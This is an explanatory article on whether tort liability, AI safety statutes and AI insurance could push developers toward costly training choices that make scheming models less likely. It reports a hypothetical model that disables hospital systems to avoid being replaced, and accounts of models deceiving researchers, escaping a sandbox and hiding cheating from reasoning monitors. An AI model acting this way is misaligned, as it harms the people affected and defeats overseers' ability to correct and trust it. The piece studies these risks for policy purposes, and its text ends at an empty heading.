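# Can liability and insurance reward training choices that reduce rare catastrophic AI failures?

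## How liability and insurance could affect the way a model is trained

Liability law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause. Insurance lets them transfer that cost to an insurer for a regular fee. Lawyers and economists have long argued over whether the two together make people more or less careful, and the debate now extends to artificial intelligence. A company that trains a powerful AI model makes choices during training that may affect whether the model causes a disaster, perhaps much later. Some of the safer choices are more expensive, take longer or reduce the model's performance. Could the prospect of paying damages, or the price of an insurance policy, lead the company to make those choices anyway?

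### Scheming, and why it forces a choice

The disaster considered here starts with a model that is scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as misalignment combined with covertness. A misaligned model has goals that differ from what its developers or deployers want (a deployer is a business that uses or resells a model someone else trained), and a covert one conceals its aims, actions or abilities from human oversight. A model that openly refuses an instruction is not scheming, and neither is one that makes an honest mistake. The worrying case is a model that behaves well whenever it may be under test and stops once it judges that nobody can correct it.

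A model could scheme without anyone designing it to deceive. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) calls scheming a "convergent strategy", because hiding from people who would correct the model is useful for almost any goal they would object to. The evidence is weaker than the theoretical argument. When that paper appeared in October 2025, most of the evidence came from controlled tests in which researchers had given the model a misaligned goal, and the evidence from models not given one was preliminary. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) divides the claim into parts, including that AI systems may have goals that diverge from ours and that they may tend to pursue those goals on their own initiative. It finds good reasons to think scheming is possible in theory. A system could still have one of these properties without the others.

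Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This makes models much better at long tasks, but the score reflects only what the grader can check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that pursues its developers' goals and a model that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right behavior. Pushing harder on the score makes a model more capable but possibly less trustworthy, so a developer that wants to reduce this risk may have to give up some capability.

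OpenAI faced a trade-off between capability and safety in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, but it can also lead a model to bypass restrictions. Gangwar adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, which comes close to scheming but does not establish that it had a hidden goal.

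### Four costly training choices

A costly training choice is a decision to give up some capability, time or money to make scheming less likely. For example, a developer could avoid penalising a model's written reasoning (the "chain of thought" that many models produce before they answer), so that a monitor can still use it to see what the model is about to do. The developer could also limit the kinds of reinforcement learning that teach a model to please its grader, train the model on the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it, or delay a release to retrain the model.

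Some of these training choices demand much more of a developer than others. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses the phrase "monitorability tax" for the training efficiency or performance a developer may lose by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Restricting reinforcement learning probably reduces capability most directly. Training on reasons seems to demand much less. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effective dataset of only 3 million tokens (fragments of words), which is tiny by the field's standards. A developer hardly needs an insurer's encouragement to do that, so liability and insurance are more relevant to the choices that demand more.

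Developers sometimes delay training even though delay is expensive. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. NPR reported that the company also paused training of its most advanced models in September. OpenAI publicly attributed the September decisions to its own safety standard, at a time when the whole industry was under political pressure. Any effect of liability or insurance would add to the effect of motives like these.

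It is uncertain how far any of the four choices reduces scheming. Google has some evidence for leaving the written reasoning alone. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning. During that run, the share of cheating that the model did silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces a loss of readability to rewards that score the wrong thing, and lists accidental leakage of the reasoning into the grading as a further danger. A firm rule against shaping the reasoning directly may even give up a safety gain. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, find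 it plausible, "though far from clear", that some ways of doing so would make models substantially better aligned.

The evidence on the other training choices is also unsettled. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with its grader over a reinforcement learning run without safety training, which is a reason to limit such training. But this doesn't establish scheming, because their definition deliberately covers both models that pursue the score for its own sake and models that pursue it as cover for some further aim. Kutasov and colleagues report that teaching reasons reduced misbehaviour in tests, but also that training on cases resembling a test improved the test result without improving separate audits. These findings concern behaviour in experiments, and nobody can yet say how much any of these choices lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

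### Two routes from money to training

Liability gives a developer a reason to build a safer model if it expects that model to do less harm and so to reduce the damages it must pay. An insurer that has agreed to pay those damages also has an interest in lowering them, and can charge less to developers that make the safer choice or refuse to cover those that do not.

As an everyday example with invented numbers, suppose a warehouse close to other buildings has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fire that spreads and does $2 million of damage to the neighbours. Suppose also that sprinklers would halve that chance.

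Under strict liability, the owner pays for the harm he causes whether or not he took reasonable care. Sprinklers cut his expected bill from $20,000 a year to $10,000, so any system that costs less than $10,000 a year is worth installing. Under negligence, he pays only for harm he causes by failing to take reasonable care, so what he owes depends on what a court thinks reasonable care includes. If it includes sprinklers, installing them cuts an otherwise careful owner's expected bill from $20,000 to nothing. If it does not, he owes nothing either way, so sprinklers save him no money even if they would prevent many fires.

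An insurer would assess the risk to decide whether to cover the warehouse, on what terms and at what price. This assessment is called underwriting, and the price is the premium. Under strict liability, the premium will start from the $20,000 of expected damages, or $10,000 with sprinklers, and add something for expenses, profit and the capital the insurer must hold against a bad year. In expectation the owner is no better off than before, but he exchanges a small chance of ruin at some unknown date for a certain yearly bill, which is smaller if he installs sprinklers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks this matters a great deal for AI companies, because it makes them pay now for large damages that might come later. Trout has a commercial interest, since he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that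 competes in the market for AI insurance, though he says he finished the research before joining and without its money.

The insurer can also make sprinklers a condition of cover, send an inspector, or refuse a claim if the owner was grossly negligent. Trout writes that as Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, fire insurers encouraged building in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. They had a better reason to do so than any one householder. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers most of the street gets much of that benefit, while the home's owner gets none of it.

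The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a fire causes $2 million in losses and the limit is $1 million, the warehouse owner must pay the other $1 million himself. An exclusion removes coverage for a kind of loss, such as damage from any fire that starts in stored fireworks.

Insurance also creates two problems. One is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. An insured warehouse owner may let the sprinklers rust, for example. The other is adverse selection. If the insurer cannot tell warehouses apart and charges them all the same, the owners of the most dangerous ones buy the most cover because it is a bargain for them, while careful owners tend to leave. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, there is agreement that insurance sometimes reduces harm despite these problems, but dispute over how often and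 under what conditions. In his model, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the policy creates, and the potential moral hazard grows with the policy limit. This is a problem for insuring catastrophes, because only a very high limit gives the insurer much incentive to prevent them.

### What the sprinkler discount needs

Insurance discounts for sprinklers work because the insurer can see that the sprinklers are installed, knows roughly how much they help, and can offer a saving worth having. Each of these conditions is in doubt for AI training.

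Insurers cannot easily tell how a model was trained, because training happens inside the company and the finished model does not show how it was done. Records might help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and an insurer could in principle ask to read it. Without such records, the insurer has to base premiums on what it can observe from outside. Trout mentions company size, scale of deployment and economic sector, and argues that even crude premiums of this sort would restrain the industry, because they rise with activity. They might, but a premium rewards a costly training choice only if it depends on that choice. A fire premium based on floor area charges a large warehouse more than a small one, but gives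 neither owner a reason to install sprinklers.

It is also hard to estimate how much the precaution helps. Fire insurers can learn from centuries of fires, but no scheming model has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no loss record. Trout thinks the general complaint about missing data is overdone, since every new risk starts without a record and it is fairly cheap to stress-test a live AI system. Cyber insurers face intelligent attackers who adapt to each defence, and he expects AI to pose less of this problem, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators." But scheming is the case at issue here, and stress tests are least informative about a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

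Even a steep discount on an ordinary insurance premium could look small compared with what a developer might lose by making a costly training choice. Installing sprinklers takes only some pipework, but such a choice may make the developer lose its lead over competitors in what Trout describes as a winner-take-most race for a market that could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

### Small harms and catastrophes

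Some of the harm AI systems do to their users is frequent and small, such as when a chatbot quotes the wrong price or a coding tool deletes a file. Customers notice and complain or leave, and insurers can learn from the many claims. Trout thinks insurance has much less to correct in these cases, because sellers already lose business when their products fail.

Third parties harmed in a rare catastrophe, however, may never have used the product, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Trout lists dangers that experts and the industry warn of, including systems that help bioterrorists, cause a financial meltdown, or escape their creators' control and wreak havoc on computer systems. To give a sense of scale, he cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. Almost any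 company is judgment-proof against losses as large as the pandemic's, meaning that it could not pay the full damages and is not deterred by the part it could not pay.

Even if liability and insurance reduced everyday errors, that would not show that they can reward training choices that reduce rare catastrophic failures. An insurer that pays only for everyday errors has no reason to reward a choice that makes scheming less likely, and has some reason to discourage it if it also leaves the model less capable and more prone to error. The insurer might also favour a developer that penalises suspicious written reasoning during training, if this reduced visible misbehaviour and therefore claims. Judging by Google's small training run, the remaining misbehaviour could be harder to detect.

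## What the law now makes AI developers pay for

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most capable models, but none of their laws sets out what such a company owes the victims if its model causes a catastrophe. That depends mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which people sue over harm, and especially on negligence. In the warehouse example, negligence law gave the owner a reason to install sprinklers only if a court would expect a careful owner to have them. Likewise, it gives a developer a reason to make a costly training choice only if a court would expect a careful developer to make it.

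### How courts decide what care requires

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused him harm of a kind the law compensates.

The best-known test for breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been minding it was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to consider whether his absence put the barge's owner at fault. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

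B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is best to read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting its reinforcement learning would cost a developer $200 million in delay and lost performance, and that the disaster it fears would do $50 billion of harm. If the restriction cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $250 million of expected harm, and leaving it out is negligent. Leaving it out is reasonable if the chance falls only from 0.1% to 0.05%, because the restriction then prevents just $25 million of expected harm. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten about a kind of disaster that has never happened, so the developer cannot tell beforehand whether a jury would find it negligent.

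Jurors rarely do this calculation. A judge usually asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the most readily available evidence is what others in the industry do. That evidence is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also Hand's decision, two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag in adopting a useful device. Radios, however, were cheap and their purpose was obvious. The case for holding a developer liable is much weaker when the training method it left out is very expensive and researchers still dispute its benefit.

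This industry also has few established customs. Dean Ball, a policy writer, notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because the standard of care is hard to define. Where best practices do exist, a developer can already offer its compliance with them as evidence of reasonable care, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

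Leaving the model's written reasoning alone, one of the four training choices described earlier, may be becoming a custom. In May 2026, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that OpenAI had discovered that it accidentally graded some of the reasoning of several recent models, which "isn't supposed to happen". A developer that did this on purpose might therefore have trouble defending itself. But OpenAI found no sign that the accident had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, so a plaintiff would still struggle to link such a lapse to any harm. No comparable custom helps a plaintiff who claims that a developer did too much reinforcement learning or released a model a few months too soon.

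### A suit over a training method

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model with a hidden aim. Eight months later, the model is running software for a chain of hospitals, learns that the hospitals plan to replace it, and disables their systems to stop them. Two hundred patients die. One patient's family sues the developer, and the family's expert testifies that a published training method would have made the model less likely to scheme.

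Duty is probably the easy part. American courts generally recognise a duty of care when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury to others. Software companies usually disclaim liability in their terms of service, but the patient never agreed to any. (A business that lost only money because the hospitals closed would have a harder time, since courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss to strangers.)

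Breach is harder to prove, because the developer's lawyers show that no competitor used the method. The family can cite *The T.J. Hooper*, but it still has to persuade the jury that the method was available, worked on models of this size and was worth its cost. That is difficult when most of the research comes from experiments that fall well short of a catastrophe. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, and their best evidence might be a memo showing that the developer's safety staff recommended the method and a manager rejected it to meet a launch date.

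Even with that memo, the family has to prove causation, meaning that the patient would more likely than not have lived if the developer had used the method. Suppose the method would have prevented 40 of every 100 disasters like this one. The chance that it would have prevented any given disaster is then only 40%, so all 100 families lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 40 disasters it could have prevented. Even a method that halves the risk, like the sprinklers, falls just short of the standard if the plaintiff has only statistics. Some states compensate people for a lost chance of survival, but mostly in suits against doctors.

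The family is unlikely to have even a reliable figure of 40%, because the model that safer training would have produced does not exist. Someone could train it at enormous expense, but that would produce only one model, and its good behaviour in a courtroom demonstration would prove little if a scheming model also behaves well when tested.

Legal scholars disagree about how general this problem is. Mark Geistfeld, in a paper abstract that the torts professor Christopher Robinette has posted, writes that the opacity of AI decisions has led many of his colleagues to conclude that proving negligence or a product defect will ordinarily be infeasible. Weil and Arnold are more hopeful, and expect that it will generally be possible to attribute harm to a particular AI system and hold the companies behind it accountable. They may well be right about the system. The hospital's logs could show beyond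 doubt that the model shut down the equipment. In a negligence suit, though, the family has to trace the deaths to something the developer carelessly did or left undone, and showing which model did the damage gets it only part of the way. (Under strict liability, which Weil favours for some AI harms, this second step would largely fall away.)

A good lawyer would probably build the case on failures outside training, such as ignoring an alarm from the monitoring system, skipping a test that the developer's rivals run, or taking two days to shut the model down after the first hospital called. Jurors understand these failures, and it is easier to show that a prompt shutdown would have saved lives than that different training would have. So negligence law gives developers a reason to monitor and respond well, but much less reason to give up capability during training.

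The last cost a developer may face is damages. A jury could award large sums for 200 deaths, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay them, but it could not cover the losses from a much bigger disaster. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the threat of liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to put such risks aside. This argument is about how managers think, so it would hold even if the family's case were strong.

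### Whether a model is a product

The family could also sue under product liability, which applies to companies that sell defective goods. A manufacturer is strictly liable if an item leaves the factory with a flaw that is not part of its design, such as a crack in a bottle. A complaint about a training method would be about the design itself. For such complaints, many American courts follow the American Law Institute's *Third Restatement* of 1998, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. As Ball notes, this weighing of risk against usefulness is more like negligence than strict liability.

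So the family must again prove that a safer way of training existed and would have helped. What competitors did matters less now, because an alternative can be reasonable before anyone sells it. But the developer can reply that the safer model would have been less capable, and so a worse product. A court would have to weigh the lost capability against the reduction in risk, which again requires numbers nobody has.

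California has a rule that is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The family would still have to show that the design caused the harm, but the developer would then have to justify how it trained the model. Of existing American rules, this one probably comes closest to rewarding a costly training choice.

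All of this assumes that a model is a product, and the evidence on that comes from suits over chatbots. The leading one is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her teenage son, who had talked with a chatbot for months, took his own life. The company moved to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law does not apply to a service and that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words (motion excerpted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). On May 21, 2025, the federal judge let the claims for product liability and deceptive practices go ahead, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reported. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

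This is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. The ruling also concerned how a company designed an app, so it leaves open whether a court would treat a general model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as a product and the training method as its design. Another uncertainty is Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company could have tried to rely on that law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, it chose to win on ordinary defamation grounds because an unfavorable ruling could have deprived it of both Section 230 protection and the argument that AI output is speech.

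Newer suits are more like the hospital case because the victims never used the product. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on firearms and timing. The developer can also argue in such a case that the criminal's own decision broke the chain of causation. It could not make that argument if a scheming model caused the harm, because there would be no human wrongdoer between the model and the harm.

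### What legislatures have added

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to training more directly than any other American bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for damages, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Ball calls it a tort liability bill, though not a strict liability one. Courts judging reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers, so industry custom would have remained important.

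A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, welcome the change because they doubt that liability would make many kinds of AI safer and think reporting will at least produce data. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, is less pleased and attributes the weaker text to tech industry lobbying.

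SB 53 caps the penalty for breaking the act at $1 million per violation, even when a disaster kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The cap does not limit what victims can claim in tort. A developer could owe the penalty for abandoning a training practice it promised in its framework, but not for skipping one it never promised, which gives it some reason to promise little. The $1 million is also trivial compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. The act does cover something close to scheming. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Such a report could later help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger.

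New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template that has in effect become a national standard.

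All three laws contain a federal safe harbour, which lets a developer meet some of its state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the safe harbour covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers risk assessment and audits. It does not protect anyone from a suit for damages.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety and transparency reports. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) dates the bill to February 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property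 damage. A developer could therefore have been liable for carelessly causing serious injury to 99 people but not 100. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities and that intent would be very hard to prove. The bill would have removed, for catastrophes only, whatever small reward negligence law now offers for safer training. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

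Some bills in Congress would expand AI developers' liability and others would limit it, but none has passed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. That would settle the question *Garcia* left open. Design claims under the act would still generally depend on showing a reasonable alternative design, so the hospital victim's family would have much the same trouble with proof. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would give developers immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client and it makes a mistake, as long as the developer publishes certain information about the model and was not reckless. Because the bill concerns professional errors, it would have little effect on the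 liability of a developer that had lost control of its model.

Other proposals are still being developed. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that covers both liability protections and preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). By contrast, Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

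### The European Union's new rules

European law will soon be much stricter than American law, at least on paper. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

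The manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test applies to the finished model, so the hospital victim's family would not need to name a better training method or find a competitor that used one. The family would argue that people are entitled to expect a model not to disable a hospital. A costly training choice that makes such a failure less likely lowers the developer's expected bill, as sprinklers do for an owner under strict liability.

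The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, though the order must be proportionate and the court must protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

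Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, although an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. The directive sets no ceiling on total liability, whereas the old one let member states set one. Much of the cost of a catastrophe could still fall outside the directive. If a scheming model brought down a payment network, for example, the banks and shops would get nothing under it, and neither would a customer whose only loss was financial.

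A developer also escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has chosen to remove this defence. The defence seems to fit a scheming model that behaves well in every test. But the EU's Court of Justice read it narrowly in 1997, holding that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. It is unclear whether a court would side with claimants, who would point to the many papers warning of scheming, or with developers, who would answer that knowing a defect is possible is not the same as being able to find it in a particular model.

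In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for everyone the first directive leaves out. It was meant to help people who sue under national negligence rules. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI system's harmful output, which is the link the family could not prove in the American suit. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a business that suffers a loss in Europe has to rely on its own country's law.

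### What the developers say they want

OpenAI has changed its public position on liability more than once. In March 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that companies that volunteered their models for government review could receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). That August, OpenAI (2025) urged California not to let a liability regime push smaller developers out of the state. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444. A month later its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the bill's liability shield and had merely been silent about it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's sponsor, quoted in Transformer, describing it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

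In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a federal framework built on the three state laws. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the framework includes liability and "no blanket safe harbors" in exchange for preempting state laws on frontier safety. The liability commitment is hard to assess. Reviewers at the Institute for Security and Technology, in a markup of the blueprint also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, object that the liability provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. They also warn that preemption could remove the state laws before the federal system works.

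Anthropic has been more consistent. It opposed SB 3444, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that the law should not give developers a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) argued that complying with a federal regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law, and that Congress should leave common-law claims alone. It also wanted companies that fail to test, publish or report to face penalties that rise with their worldwide revenue, which would make the penalties far larger than SB 53's.

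Anthropic's later conduct led some allies to doubt it. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and critics complained that it made a dangerous model harder to block (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Later that month, it told Newsom that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). Such an order could stop a badly trained model before it did harm, without anyone having to price the risk.

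Opposing immunity matters because a shield like SB 3444's would block the negligence suit. Weil and Arnold add that a safe harbour for developers who meet light reporting duties would greatly weaken their incentive to take precautions the rules do not expressly require. (Weil is not a neutral observer, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.) No American statute now requires any of the four training choices. But Anthropic's framework asks Congress to preserve existing negligence law, not to strengthen it. A developer can sincerely support that and still expect to pay no damages for rejecting a safer training method that none of its competitors used.

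## What AI insurers cover and what they check

An insurer could in principle require a developer to use a safer training method as a condition of cover, even if no court would call the developer negligent for rejecting that method. To do so, the insurer would have to cover the developer and examine how the developer trains its models. But most insurers are now trying to exclude AI losses from their policies, and those that want AI business mostly sell to companies that use a model someone else trained.

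### Insurers withdraw from AI

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure outsiders or damage outsiders' property. Older policies usually neither mention nor exclude generative AI, so an insurer may owe money for AI accidents it never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a July 2026 estimate by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) was silent. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if insurers worry about silent cover.

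Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that insurers across the United States can adopt. Its exclusions for generative AI took effect on January 1, 2026. One form removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, and a third is for policies that cover a company's products. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleges that AI played a part.

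State regulators generally have to approve new policy wording. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that they had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. It also counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The 80% is a share of requests, so it is a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to use it. Other insurers still cover AI losses under cyber or professional policies, but only up to a small part of the policy limit.

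The exclusions may soon broaden, because ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting an exclusion for AI agents. In the hospital example, a general liability insurer that had added ISO's broadest exclusion to the policy could refuse to pay, and would then have no financial reason to care how the model was trained.

### The companies that sell AI cover

A small number of companies sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Several of them are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers bear most or all of the losses.

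AIUC has the highest limit, at $50 million. It sells to companies that build or use AI agents, including the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIUC's public materials offer cover when an agent makes things up, infringes intellectual property or leaks data. AIUC ties the policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. If the hospital chain had a $50 million policy that paid in full, it would provide $250,000 for each of the 200 deaths.

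Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage for AI systems that perform badly, produce false statements or break regulations. Its backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital, which insure through the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla also sells a warranty that AI vendors can use to reassure their customers. Leung and colleagues note that Armilla uses public catalogues of AI security threats to price the warranty. Those catalogues mostly describe ways to attack or misuse a system, such as hiding instructions in a document that an AI agent will read.

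Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The buyer is usually a company that has promised its customers a certain level of performance. For example, a company might guarantee that its software for screening mortgage applications has an error rate of no more than 2%. If the rate rises above that, the company owes its customers money and Munich Re covers the cost, up to a limit on each guarantee. The price rises with use, and the company has to report results regularly. Munich Re insures a real mortgage-screening tool, which it evaluated before insuring.

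Munich Re's checks reveal much more about a model than a questionnaire does. But they measure accuracy on a narrow task, where errors show up in the results, and a scheming model could meet its accuracy target every month.

Testudo began selling policies in January 2026 for medium and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policies cover lawsuits filed while the policy is in force. Testudo also compiles litigation data, and found that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This data should help it price copyright and defamation claims, but is of little use for pricing the risk of scheming, which has no loss record.

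CFC and Beazley, two specialist insurers in the Lloyd's market, have added AI to policies they already sell to ordinary businesses. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. Leung and colleagues associate CFC mainly with intellectual property disputes and Beazley with claims over biased decisions. Beazley's underwriters now ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI and make the answers a condition of cover, which is more than many competitors do. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, quoted by CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI and could not always tell whether a customer used AI at all.

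AXA XL may come closest to examining training. Since October 2024 it has sold an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It covers poisoned data (training data that someone has corrupted), infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. CSIS argues that such customers are easier to underwrite because the insurer can verify where the training data came from and how the company validated the model, but it gives no example of AXA XL checking a frontier model. An insurer that knew where the data came from would still learn very little about whether the developer had limited reinforcement learning or left the model's reasoning alone.

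### What AIUC-1 requires

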